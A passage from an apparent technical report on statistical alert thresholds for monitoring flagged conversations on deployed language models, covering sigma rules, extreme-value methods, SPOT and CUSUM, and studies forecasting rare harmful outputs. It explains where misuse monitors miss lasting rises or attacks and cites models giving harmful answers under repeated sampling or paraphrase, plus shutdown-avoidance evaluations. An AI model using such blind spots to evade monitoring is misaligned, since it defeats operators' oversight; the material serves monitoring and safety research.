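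A calm baseline can instead cause false alarms. If people use a new model equally on all days at first and a weekly cycle appears later, limits of 70 and 130 will raise a false alarm about every ten days, mostly because quiet weekends fall below 70. Separate limits for weekdays and weekends help once the cycle exists, but 28 days include only eight weekend days from which to estimate the weekend limits. Operators can use all 28 days to estimate a single spread if they first divide each day's count by the average for that type of day.

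Successive days may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the calendar. For example, a news story or a popular jailbreak can keep flags high for a week. A metric's *autocorrelation* is the correlation between its value on one day and its value on an earlier day. Nixon and colleagues found that busy and quiet periods tend to persist for many models, though they measured the gaps between requests, not daily counts. In other settings, such patterns can last much longer than a week. *Statistical process control of mortality series* reports that autocorrelation reached back 24 months in monthly deaths in Australian and New Zealand intensive-care units.

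The effect of correlation between days depends on how the operator measures spread. Many control charts use differences between successive values, as Quesenberry's simulation did. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, they differ less than independent days would, so this method gives only 71% of the true standard deviation. Three-sigma limits based on this estimate produce a false alarm about once a month. The ordinary sample standard deviation, calculated from 28 such days, is only about 4% too low. But if the correlation halves with each further day of separation, the 28 days determine the mean only as precisely as ten independent days. False alarms also come in clusters, so one harmless busy week can fill the review queue.

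*The CHEWMA Chart* describes two remedies for autocorrelation, developed for industrial processes. The operator can predict each day's value from earlier ones and monitor the prediction errors, or can adjust the limits to allow for it. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for applying such methods to deployed language models, whose interactions depend on one another. Autocorrelation is hard to estimate for a new service. An estimate from 28 days has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so a true autocorrelation of 0.3 is hard to distinguish from none.

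### Heavy tails and a bound for any distribution

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. One example is the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal curve in the middle. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it puts 1.4% of days beyond three standard deviations, about five times the normal figure. It puts about one day in 310 beyond five standard deviations, compared with one day in 4,800 years for the normal distribution.

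When a metric has heavy tails, raising the threshold from 3 to 5 standard deviations reduces false alarms far less than the normal distribution suggests. The best-known example is the "25-standard-deviation" market moves that Goldman Sachs reported in August 2007, discussed in the section on market risk. Language-model metrics based on length are likely to have heavy tails. Xiang and colleagues found that a combination of two heavy-tailed distributions best described prompt lengths on general-purpose models, so a few huge prompts can dominate a daily total of words processed. A count of flagged conversations is less affected by extreme values because each conversation adds at most one.

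An operator who doesn't trust any assumed distribution can use Cantelli's inequality. For every distribution with a finite mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of a value at or above μ + kσ is at most 1/(1 + k²).

To prove this, let Y = X − μ. If Y ≥ kσ, then (Y + u)² ≥ (kσ + u)² for any constant u ≥ 0. The chance of this is at most the average of (Y + u)² divided by (kσ + u)², which is (σ² + u²)/(kσ + u)². Choosing u = σ/k minimizes this bound and gives 1/(1 + k²).

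For k = 3 the bound is 10%, compared with a probability of 0.135% under the normal distribution. The bound can't be lowered without further assumptions, because one distribution reaches it exactly. A metric that is about 97 on 90% of days and 130 on the other 10% has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so it reaches the threshold of 130 on 10% of days.

The guarantee requires high thresholds. Keeping false alarms at or below 1% of days takes k = 9.95, or a threshold of about 200 flags. Guaranteeing the normal distribution's 0.135% takes k = 27, or about 372 flags. Even at the lower threshold, a lasting 50% rise in flags would almost never set off an alarm. If the operator can assume that the distribution has a single peak, the chance of falling outside three-sigma limits on either side is at most 4.9%, still 18 times the nominal rate.

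Cantelli's inequality also doesn't correct for a calm baseline, because its bound depends on the true standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is twice the baseline estimate, a threshold at k = 3 is only 1.5 true standard deviations above the mean, and the bound on the probability of exceeding it rises from 10% to 31%.

### Repairs and their limits

*Robust* estimates of spread, such as the median distance from the median, change little when a few days are extreme. Suppose a 28-day baseline has 26 days that scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and two days that reach 150. The ordinary rule gives a threshold of about 153, while a robust one gives about 130. If the two days were attacks, the robust threshold is better, because the ordinary one would miss a repeat at least about half the time. If they were harmless school deadlines, the robust threshold will raise a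 false alarm at every deadline. In a quiet month, the two odd days may be the operator's only evidence of how much normal use can vary.

Transformations change the scale so that the data look more normal. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 0.5 whatever the mean. Three-sigma limits around the square root of 100 are 8.5 and 11.5, or about 72 and 132 flags. These limits suit counts with a long upper tail slightly better than the untransformed limits of 70 and 130. But Does and colleagues report that transforming the data and averaging several observations both often fail when the data are skewed or heavy-tailed. Both methods bring the middle of the distribution close to normal, but control limits depend on its tails.

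*Empirical quantiles* don't require the operator to assume a shape for the distribution. The operator sorts the baseline values and sets the threshold at a chosen rank, such as the level that 1% of days exceeded. Using the highest of 28 days gives an expected false-alarm rate of 3.4%, as the previous section showed, but the rate for a particular baseline can be much higher. Under the formula behind the rule of three, also explained there, an operator with 28 independent days can be 95% confident only that the actual rate is below about 10%. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 independent days, and matching the normal distribution's 0.135% takes about six years.

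Menssen and Rathjens tested several simple rules for setting limits in toxicology, where laboratories compare the untreated animals in a new study with those in earlier ones. On simulated data with overdispersion and skew, limits set at the historical minimum and maximum, by a binomial control chart, or at two standard deviations from the mean all failed to keep the false-alarm rate at its target.

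A bootstrap method did best. It fits an overdispersed model to the past data and uses it to simulate many histories, each with one future result. It refits the model to each history, then adjusts the multiplier that replaces k until the intended share of simulated future results falls inside the limits. Because it adjusts the upper and lower limits separately, it can handle skewed counts. This is probably the best of these fixes for a provider with a few weeks of counts, but it assumes the fitted model will also describe future data.

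A method that computes a threshold from the baseline alone can't account for variation the baseline never contained. Two services could have identical records for their first 28 days, and then in week six one of them could gain thousands of students whose questions confuse the classifier. The method would give both services the same threshold, although they need different ones. More careful statistics can reduce the resulting false alarms only by accident. The wider limits of 63 and 137, for example, are meant to protect against an unlucky sample, but if the standard deviation later doubles to 20, they also reduce false alarms from one every 7 or 8 days to one every 16. To do better, the operator needs information from outside the baseline, such as an older model's records or a simulated surge.

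### Where the sigma rule is good enough

The sigma rule works reasonably well when a metric sums many small, independent contributions, has a long record covering its weekly cycle, and can be monitored with a threshold only a moderate number of standard deviations from the mean. It can also detect large failures even when the baseline is poor. If a classifier breaks and the daily count falls from 100 to 20, any lower limit between 50 and 75 will catch it the same day.

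Thresholds set in standard deviations work poorly for rare categories. Suppose attempts to build a weapon produce one flag every 20 days on average. A 28-day baseline then has a 25% chance of containing no flags. If it contains none, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, and any later flag sets off an alarm. For counts with many zeros, *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) recommends at least 1,000 baseline observations, which is nearly three years of daily totals. Reviewing every flag in a rare category is simpler than setting a threshold on the daily count.

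If a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in ten minutes, one a week may be acceptable, but Does and colleagues warn that too many can lead people to ignore the monitor. An operator can detect an unusually calm baseline early by comparing the number of false alarms with the number the rule predicts. If the nominal rate of 0.27% were correct and days were independent, the chance of two or more false alarms in the first four weeks of monitoring would be about 0.3%. An operator who gets two should therefore suspect the baseline before chance.

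## Thresholds set by extreme-value statistics

Unlike the sigma rule, *extreme-value statistics* models only the largest observations and uses them to estimate how large rarer ones may be. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the 1953 North Sea storm, whose floods killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Scientists then had to find a dike height that waves would almost never exceed. Similarly, an operator with only four weeks of records may need to find a threshold that gives about one false alarm a year.

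### The peaks-over-threshold method

The standard method, *peaks over threshold*, has five steps. The "threshold" in its name is the cutoff in step 1, not the alert threshold, which the operator computes at the end.

1. Choose a high cutoff t, such as the value that 2% of observations exceed.
2. Collect the observations above t, called peaks, and subtract t from each to get its excess. N_t is the number of peaks.
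3. Fit a *generalised Pareto distribution* to the excesses. In this distribution, the chance that an excess is larger than x is (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ). The scale σ reflects the typical size of an excess, and the *tail index* γ says how slowly the probability of ever larger values falls.
4. Choose q, the acceptable probability that a normal observation sets off an alarm.
5. Compute the alert threshold z_q = t + (σ/γ)((qn/N_t)^(−γ) − 1), where n is the number of observations in the baseline.

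The formula in step 5 combines two estimates. A share N_t/n of all observations lies above t, and of these, a share (1 + γ(z − t)/σ)^(−1/γ) lies above a higher value z. Setting the product of the two shares to q and solving for z gives z_q. If γ is zero, the excesses follow an exponential distribution and the threshold is t + σ ln(N_t/(qn)).

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies step 3. For nearly all common distributions, the distribution of the excesses over t approaches the generalised Pareto form as t rises towards the largest possible value. The operator therefore doesn't need to know the shape of the whole distribution. A positive γ means a heavy tail, a γ of zero means a tail that falls about exponentially, and a negative γ means that the values have an upper limit.

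The theorem describes a limit, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular cutoff is high enough. The fit also assumes the peaks are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore calls the resulting threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee".

### What thirteen peaks can show

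Twenty-eight daily totals are too few for this method, because on average fewer than one would lie above the 98% point. The same 28 days give 672 hourly values, about 13 of them above that point. Suppose a service larger than the one in the running example averages 100 flags an hour, with t at 120 and σ at 4. The operator sets q to 1 in 10,000, which allows one false alarm about every 14 months.

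| Tail index γ | Alert threshold | With t = 120 and σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | t + 3.6σ | 135 |
| 0 | t + 5.3σ | 141 |
| 0.3 | t + 12.8σ | 171 |
| 0.6 | t + 37.6σ | 270 |

An attack that pushed the hourly count to 160 would set off an alarm in the first two rows but not in the others.

The first row is close to what normally distributed counts would give. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, such counts have a true threshold of 137. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain that the normal distribution's γ is zero only in the limit, and that it approaches this limit so slowly that fits to real samples give a negative value.

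The estimate of γ has a standard error of about (1 + γ)/√N_t. For 13 peaks and a true γ of 0.3, this gives 0.36, though the formula is only rough for so few peaks. Estimates of 0 and 0.6 are both within one standard error of the truth, so the operator can't tell from the data whether the threshold should be 141 or 270. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 169 peaks, or nearly a year of hourly values at the same cutoff.

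Lowering the cutoff to the 90% point gives 67 peaks in the month and reduces the standard error to 0.16. But many of these peaks are not extreme, and including them can bias the extrapolation. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing the cutoff. They suggest a minimum of about 20 peaks, which is more than 28 days of data provide at the 98% point. They also consider fixed percentages inappropriate, because the share of data treated as extreme should shrink as the sample grows, though Siffer and colleagues use the 98% point in practice. *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation* (2018) describes an estimator of γ that corrects for the bias but has a larger variance than the ordinary estimator.

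With small samples, estimates of γ also tend to be too low. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, simulated samples of 20 to 50 excesses from known generalised Pareto distributions. The fits underestimated γ and overestimated σ, but the second error only partly offset the first, so extrapolating far into the tail tended to understate the size of extreme events. An alert threshold set this way would tend to be too low and cause more false alarms than planned.

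Even ten times as many peaks can leave a wide confidence interval. The same paper reports a fit to 142 peaks from about 38 years of daily rainfall on the Venezuelan coast. The estimated median of the highest daily total in 50 years was 148 mm, with a 95% confidence interval from 109 to 247 mm. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, so an operator who reports a threshold with a symmetric margin of error will understate how high it may need to be.

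### When peaks come in clusters

The standard error of 0.36 assumes 13 independent peaks. If a news story keeps flags high for six hours, that single event adds six peaks to the baseline. If the 13 peaks come from four such events, they carry roughly as much information about γ as four independent peaks, and the standard error is closer to 0.65. Switching from daily to hourly values increased the number of observations, but they still cover only 28 days.

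*Declustering* is the traditional remedy. The operator treats peaks less than, say, 12 hours apart as one cluster and keeps only the highest. N_t then counts clusters, and q controls how often a new cluster of alarms begins. This suits human reviewers, who can handle several alarms in one evening as a single incident. But the operator has to choose the gap, and after declustering, the first month of data may have too few peaks left to fit a tail distribution.

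An operator can check for clustering by counting how often one peak directly follows another. If hours were independent, 13 peaks would produce about 0.26 such pairs on average, and three or more pairs would occur about 0.2% of the time. Belzile and Davison similarly checked the Venezuelan rainfall and found that very wet days were only weakly related to the days before them.

Daily and seasonal cycles also produce clusters. In their later review, Belzile and Davison analyse rainfall in Padua, Italy, and use only July to September to reduce the effect of the seasons. This still left them enough data, 3,311 rainy days, because the record covers 1878 to 2016. An operator who kept only the busiest six hours of each day would have 168 values from the first month, and three or four peaks.

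### SPOT and DSPOT

Siffer and colleagues turned the method into SPOT, an algorithm that updates the threshold as new data arrive. It calibrates t and z_q on roughly the first 1,000 values. If a later value exceeds z_q, SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the value out of the fit. If the value lies between t and z_q, SPOT adds it to the peaks, refits γ and σ, and recomputes z_q. Values below t only increase n.

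The first test of SPOT used artificial noise from a normal distribution, for which the correct threshold is known. At q = 1 in 1,000, that threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. Over 100 runs of 15,000 values, the average error was small and shrank as more data arrived. It converged to the same level whether SPOT had calibrated on 300 values or 5,000. But the noise distribution never changed, so the test can't show how SPOT performs after a calm baseline.

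The second test used recorded internet traffic. Attackers looking for weak points in a network send many SYN packets, which ask a computer to open a connection. Siffer and colleagues measured the share of SYN packets in each 50-millisecond window. They calibrated SPOT on 1,000 windows (50 seconds of traffic) from one day, then ran it on a recording from the next day with q set to 1 in 10,000. SPOT caught 86% of the malicious connections and flagged fewer than 4% of the harmless ones.

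This was a favourable case because the metric was so stable that the threshold hardly moved. The 4% also can't be compared with q, because it counts harmless connections in windows that raised an alarm, whereas q is a probability for each window. The result therefore doesn't show whether SPOT kept to its nominal false-alarm rate.

SPOT leaves values that trigger alarms out of its fit, which prevents an attack from raising the threshold. After a calm baseline, this also excludes the normal values that would correct a threshold set too low. If usage doubles and the hourly count goes from 100 to 200, every count exceeds a threshold of 141, so SPOT treats each one as an anomaly and never raises the threshold.

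DSPOT, the version of SPOT for drifting data, subtracts a moving average of recent normal values and applies SPOT to what remains, which handles gradual growth. But the moving average leaves out values that raised an alarm, so a sudden, lasting doubling would set off alarms indefinitely. The next section covers other methods for detecting such a change.

DSPOT also doesn't correct for a change in spread. Suppose the hourly count has a standard deviation of 10 and the threshold is 37 above the moving average, which gives one false alarm in 10,000 hours under the normal distribution. If the standard deviation rises to 20 while the average stays the same, false alarms initially occur about every 32 hours. Refitting then slowly raises the threshold.

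*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (Ehrlich, Callot and Aubet, 2021) measured the average gap between the intended and actual rates for such thresholds. On artificial data with a regular cycle, the gap was 0.9 percentage points for SPOT and 0.57 for DSPOT. On Twitter mentions of a company's stock, where the spread of the counts varied over time, the gaps were 0.96 and 1.08. Removing the moving average therefore did not help on the real data, and an error of one percentage point is large if the target is 1% or less. The paper's own method, a neural network that predicts both the spread and the tails, reduced the gap to 0.42 points, but a new service may not have enough records to train one.

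An unusually turbulent start causes the opposite problem. Siffer and colleagues ran DSPOT on satellite measurements of a magnetic field that had large upward peaks in the first 8,000 minutes and few afterwards. The upper threshold stayed high because DSPOT keeps every peak it records. They suggest keeping only the most recent peaks, which would reduce the influence of an unrepresentative first month but leave fewer peaks to fit.

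### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied extreme-value statistics to prompts instead of hours. A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before release, while users later send billions. The researchers wanted to predict how dangerous the worst of those later prompts would be.

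For each test prompt, they measured the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular harmful behaviour. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses may have a p slightly above zero, so a test with no harmful answers is still informative. They converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and took the ten highest scores. They then plotted the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score against the score, fitted a straight line and extended it to rarer prompts.

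A straight line on this plot means that the tail of the scores falls exponentially. The method sets γ to zero instead of estimating it, which avoids the large standard error of γ but makes the forecast wrong if the tail departs from the line. The line also implies a power law. If one prompt in n has an elicitation probability above p(n), then −ln p(n) = C × n^(−b), where C and b come from the fitted line.

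For example, suppose −ln p is 8 for the one-in-100 prompt and 4 for the one-in-1,000 prompt (probabilities of 0.03% and 1.8%). Each tenfold increase in n halves −ln p, so the forecast is 2 for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 1 for the one-in-100,000 prompt (probabilities of 14% and 37%). A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 prompts would then be likely to give harmful answers to some users.

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and four Claude models. Jones and colleagues used tests on 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. They compared their method with one that assumes the scores are normally distributed and estimates the mean and standard deviation from all test prompts, which is essentially a sigma rule.

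| | Extreme-value forecast | Forecast from mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Reduction in error from 100 to 1,000 test prompts | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. In the last row of the table, more data improved the estimates of the mean and standard deviation but hardly improved the forecast, because the assumed shape of the tail was still wrong.

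An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so these forecasts are far from precise. Most of them also predicted the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of harmful answers in general. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When Jones and colleagues averaged over random sets of questions, the two methods did about equally well.

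They suggest that the method could also support monitoring by forecasting how much longer a deployment can run at low risk. But they drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the approach to predicting a lake's temperature at depth from readings near the surface. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and shallow readings would not reveal it.

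### Producing rare outputs on purpose

Measuring the chance of a harmful answer can take thousands of samples per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to reduce that number. They made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how likely it was from the original model relative to the unsafe version. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as one thousandth of an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

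A quick test can miss harmful behavior that ordinary sampling finds with more attempts. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording also made a large difference. One harmless-looking paraphrase raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19%.

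With this method, someone setting an alert threshold can get data on rare outputs without waiting for them to occur. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognise harmful answers. It estimates only how the model responds to given prompts, and a calm first month does not show which prompts users will send later.

Angell and colleagues tested whether their estimates could predict the worst case among unseen prompts, and reported a close match. They had written 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests and split the 7,725 results at random, using 30% for the forecast and 70% for the check, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both sets. The test is therefore like forecasting a later month in which users only reword the first month's requests.

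### Forecasts that lack a rare type of event

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues when later use includes a rare, high-risk type of prompt that was absent from the test. The fitted line then describes only the common prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. If a share ε of prompts belongs to the rare type, the chance that a test of m prompts contains none while N later prompts contain at least one is (1 − ε)^m × (1 − (1 − ε)^N).

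The same formula applies to a calm baseline. If a type of event occurs on one day in 60, independently of other days, there is a 62% chance that the first 28 days contain none and the following year contains at least one.

They also found the error on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and measured the probability that a model's answer to each one would begin with an offensive word. When the method used 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability in a larger set, its forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. At the set size where each model's forecast was worst, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

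Forecasts can also be too high. With 5,000 test prompts, this happened on average for answer length and a toxicity rating, possibly because the line doesn't account for the maximum these scores can reach. On a score much like the offensive-word one, forecasts were too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Small tests therefore seem especially likely to miss the worst prompts, though this evidence comes from one dataset.

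*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an abstract of the same work under an earlier title, calls over-prediction the "safety-favorable direction". This is true of a risk forecast but not of an alert threshold, because an operator who overestimates how high normal values can go will set the threshold too high and miss real trouble.

Comparing overall traffic in the two periods can't rule out such an error. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of difference and still have extremes that are arbitrarily far apart. They did this by moving about two in every N observations far into the tail, which barely changes the overall distribution but can shift the one-in-N level (the value that one observation in N exceeds) by any amount.

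A direct assumption about the tail is more useful. Suppose the operator assumes that values above any high level will be at most ten times as common later as in the baseline, a factor that can't be estimated from the calm baseline itself. If the fit is right, computing the threshold for q/10 instead of q then keeps the false-alarm rate at or below q. In the example with t = 120 and σ = 4, this raises the threshold from 141 to 150 if γ is 0, and from 171 to 236 if γ is 0.3.

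To reduce forecast error, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures fall on the forecast line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts ruined the models, whose replies became mostly asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the error by a factor of about three. A provider could use such training to make its model's failures more predictable, but it would not make users' behaviour more predictable.

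### What the method gains over the sigma rule

The gain from extreme-value statistics is largest when a metric has heavy tails and the baseline includes some of its extreme values. Suppose hourly counts follow the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the heavy-tailed example from the previous section, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A sigma rule designed for one false alarm in 10,000 hours (14 months) sets the threshold at 137, which produces one every 11 days. The peaks-over-threshold formula with the correct parameters (γ = 1/3 and σ ≈ 8) gives a threshold of about 235, close to the true value of 228.

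With only 13 peaks, the operator is unlikely to estimate those values exactly. If the estimate of γ is one standard error too low and σ is right, the threshold is 158 and false alarms come about every 40 days, which is still better than the sigma rule. If γ is one standard error too high, the threshold is about 570 and the monitor will miss almost everything. The operator can at least see this uncertainty in the standard error. Even with the correct threshold, an attack would have to more than double the average hourly count to trigger an alert.

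Like the sigma rule, extreme-value statistics can't account for a type of event that the baseline lacks. Suppose hourly flag counts are normally distributed for 28 days, and then a large university course begins, with a deadline every two months that brings 300 flags in an hour. The theorem can still hold for the mixture of ordinary hours and deadlines, but the tail takes its limiting form only above a cutoff so high that nearly all the values beyond it come from deadlines. The baseline has no values there. A good fit to those 28 days puts the threshold near 137, so every deadline sets off a false alarm.

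The Venezuelan coast shows how large such an error can be. In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell there in three days, causing landslides and debris flows that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison report that an earlier analysis, which fitted an extreme-value distribution to each year's highest daily rainfall up to 1998, implied that such an event would happen once in about 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates. The local airport's daily records begin in 1961, so they miss a flood ten years earlier, when, according to Belzile and Davison, a neighbouring station measured 529 mm in a single day.

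## When usage changes for good: detecting the change and updating the baseline

A baseline that accurately describes its own period can still go out of date. A *regime change* is a lasting change in the process that produces a metric, while a *burst* is a temporary rise, such as a week of exam questions. The old baseline is still right after a burst, so an operator who updates it will set the threshold too high. After a harmless regime change, the old baseline is wrong, and keeping it will cause false alarms indefinitely.

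On the day a count jumps, a temporary spike and a lasting change look the same. If the provider can date a possible cause, such as a new model or classifier, a new product, a launch in another region or a price change, the operator can compare average daily flags in the two weeks before that date with the two weeks after. In the running example of 100 flags a day with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3.8, so a lasting rise of ten flags a day would be 2.6 standard errors.

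Other causes begin at a time the provider doesn't know, such as when users slowly change their habits, attackers adopt a new tool, or a business customer starts reselling access. An operator who searches every possible starting date will find some apparent changes by chance, and so needs stronger evidence than one who knows the date. A change with a known date can still be harmful, since a price cut can attract fraudsters as well as students.

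### The autumn of 2026

Japan's data-breach reports show a change without a clear date. Companies there must report leaks of personal information within three to five days of discovering them, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, publishes the monthly number of reports involving unauthorised access in its summary of recent trends, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

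| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

In spring there were fewer than 200 reports a month, or at most about 107 in 16 days. If reports arrived independently, the standard deviation would be about 10 and 830 reports would be about 70 standard deviations above that level, so the spring baseline no longer described the process.

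We can't tell a regime change from a burst by that figure alone, because the reports are not independent. One attack on a cloud provider can hit many of its customers, and the commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. An attack on the Japanese service KARTE on 13 November affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). A single attack like that could in principle produce a fortnight's worth of reports.

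The rise began before October and continued after it, which is better evidence of a lasting change. The spring average was 5.6 reports a day, which gives a three-sigma limit of about 215 for a 31-day month. July's total was just below that limit, and August's was clearly above it. In a survey, the MM Research Institute counted 52 breaches in November at companies that provide cloud services to businesses, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer. The institute found only 237 breaches of all kinds that month, so it clearly counts differently from the regulator, and its figures can't be used to extend the table.

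Spring may not have been normal either. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month. The monthly average from April to June was already more than 60% higher.

Britain saw a rise in attacks by AI agents at about the same time. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software built for testing defences, in which AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them. The weaknesses were not new. The agency did not say how many attacks there were. It named six frameworks and said that such tools come and go, so no single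 release date marks the change.

This evidence of harm to victims doesn't show how any model's own metrics moved. *Double Trouble* says only that AI is thought to have helped in many of the Japanese breaches. According to the British agency, attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. An open model running on an attacker's own computers sends no traffic to its developer. Resold access passes through a provider's logs but can look like an ordinary customer's use. So a provider's daily count of flags could have risen sharply that autumn or hardly at all.

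### Adding up small excesses

A three-sigma rule judges each day separately, which is why it takes 44 days on average to detect a lasting rise from 100 to 110 flags. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excesses from day to day:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the day's distance from the baseline mean in baseline standard deviations, and the sum C starts at zero. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets k to half the rise the operator wants to detect quickly. For a rise of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, so the operator subtracts 105 from each day's count and adds the result to the running sum, which can't go below zero.

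Suppose h is 4.77, or about 48 flags, and the counts on seven successive days are 108, 115, 97, 118, 112, 121 and 116. The sum goes 3, 13, 5, 18, 25, 41, 52, so the chart raises an alarm on the seventh day, even though no single count came near 130. The last day the sum was zero gives a rough date for the start of the change.

Maghsoodloo's (2013) university lecture notes, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, show that the chart comes from sequential testing. For each count, the operator divides its probability under the new distribution by its probability under the old one, then takes the logarithm. With normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart, the logarithm is exactly z − 0.5. The sum of these logarithms therefore measures the evidence for a change, and the reset to zero allows the change to begin on any day.

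After the change, the evidence grows by an average of D each day, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old. For a shift of δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. To keep the false-alarm rate near α, the evidence must reach about ln(1/α), so the average delay is about ln(1/α)/D days.

Khilar applies this formula to weekly monitoring of language-model traffic and argues that a campaign only slightly different from ordinary use takes longer to detect but remains detectable. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove a matching lower limit on detection delay. As the permitted average time between false alarms grows, no method can detect a change faster than the logarithm of that time, divided by D.

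A three-sigma rule with only an upper limit has a false-alarm rate (α) of 0.135% a day, or one false alarm every 741 days on average. For the same α and a rise of one standard deviation, the formula gives a detection delay of 6.6/0.5, or about 13 days, compared with 44 days for the three-sigma rule.

Operators can estimate the average wait for an alarm on a specific chart with an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) chooses for its simplicity. The formula is (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²), where Δ is the true rise in standard deviations minus k, and b is h + 1.166. If Δ is zero, the wait is b². The table uses k = 0.5 and h = 4.77, which give the same false-alarm rate as the three-sigma rule.

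| Lasting rise in the daily mean | Three-sigma rule, upper limit only | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 741 days | 741 days |
| 5 flags | 161 days | 35 days |
| 10 flags | 44 days | 10 days |
| 20 flags | 6 days | 4 days |
| 30 flags | 2 days | 2 days |

The CUSUM has no advantage for large jumps, so an operator can run both. In its standard on CUSUM charts, ISO (2011) says they detect medium-sized changes up to three times faster, a more cautious figure than the table's.

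In the Japanese figures, reports rose from 5.6 a day in spring to 7.2 a day in July and August. For Poisson counts with those means, D is about 0.2 a day, so by the formula a suitable chart of daily reports would have taken about 33 days to detect the rise. It would have raised an alarm in early August, two months before the surge.

### How a calm baseline misleads the chart

A CUSUM measures every excess in baseline standard deviations, so it also raises false alarms sooner when the baseline spread was too narrow. If the true standard deviation is 15 instead of 10, the average wait for a false alarm falls from 741 days to about 64, and at 20 it falls to about 25. With a three-sigma rule that has only an upper limit, the average wait falls to 44 and 15 days, respectively. In Maghsoodloo's derivation, the CUSUM limit is proportional to the variance, so an operator would need a limit four times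 as high if the true standard deviation were twice the baseline's.

An error in the baseline mean affects the CUSUM more than the three-sigma rule, because the CUSUM adds the same error to its running total every day. The mean of 28 days has a standard error of 1.9 flags. If the baseline mean is too low by that amount, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 180 days and the three-sigma rule about every 400. If normal use later settles five flags above the baseline, the CUSUM raises an alarm about every 35 days, even though nothing needs action.

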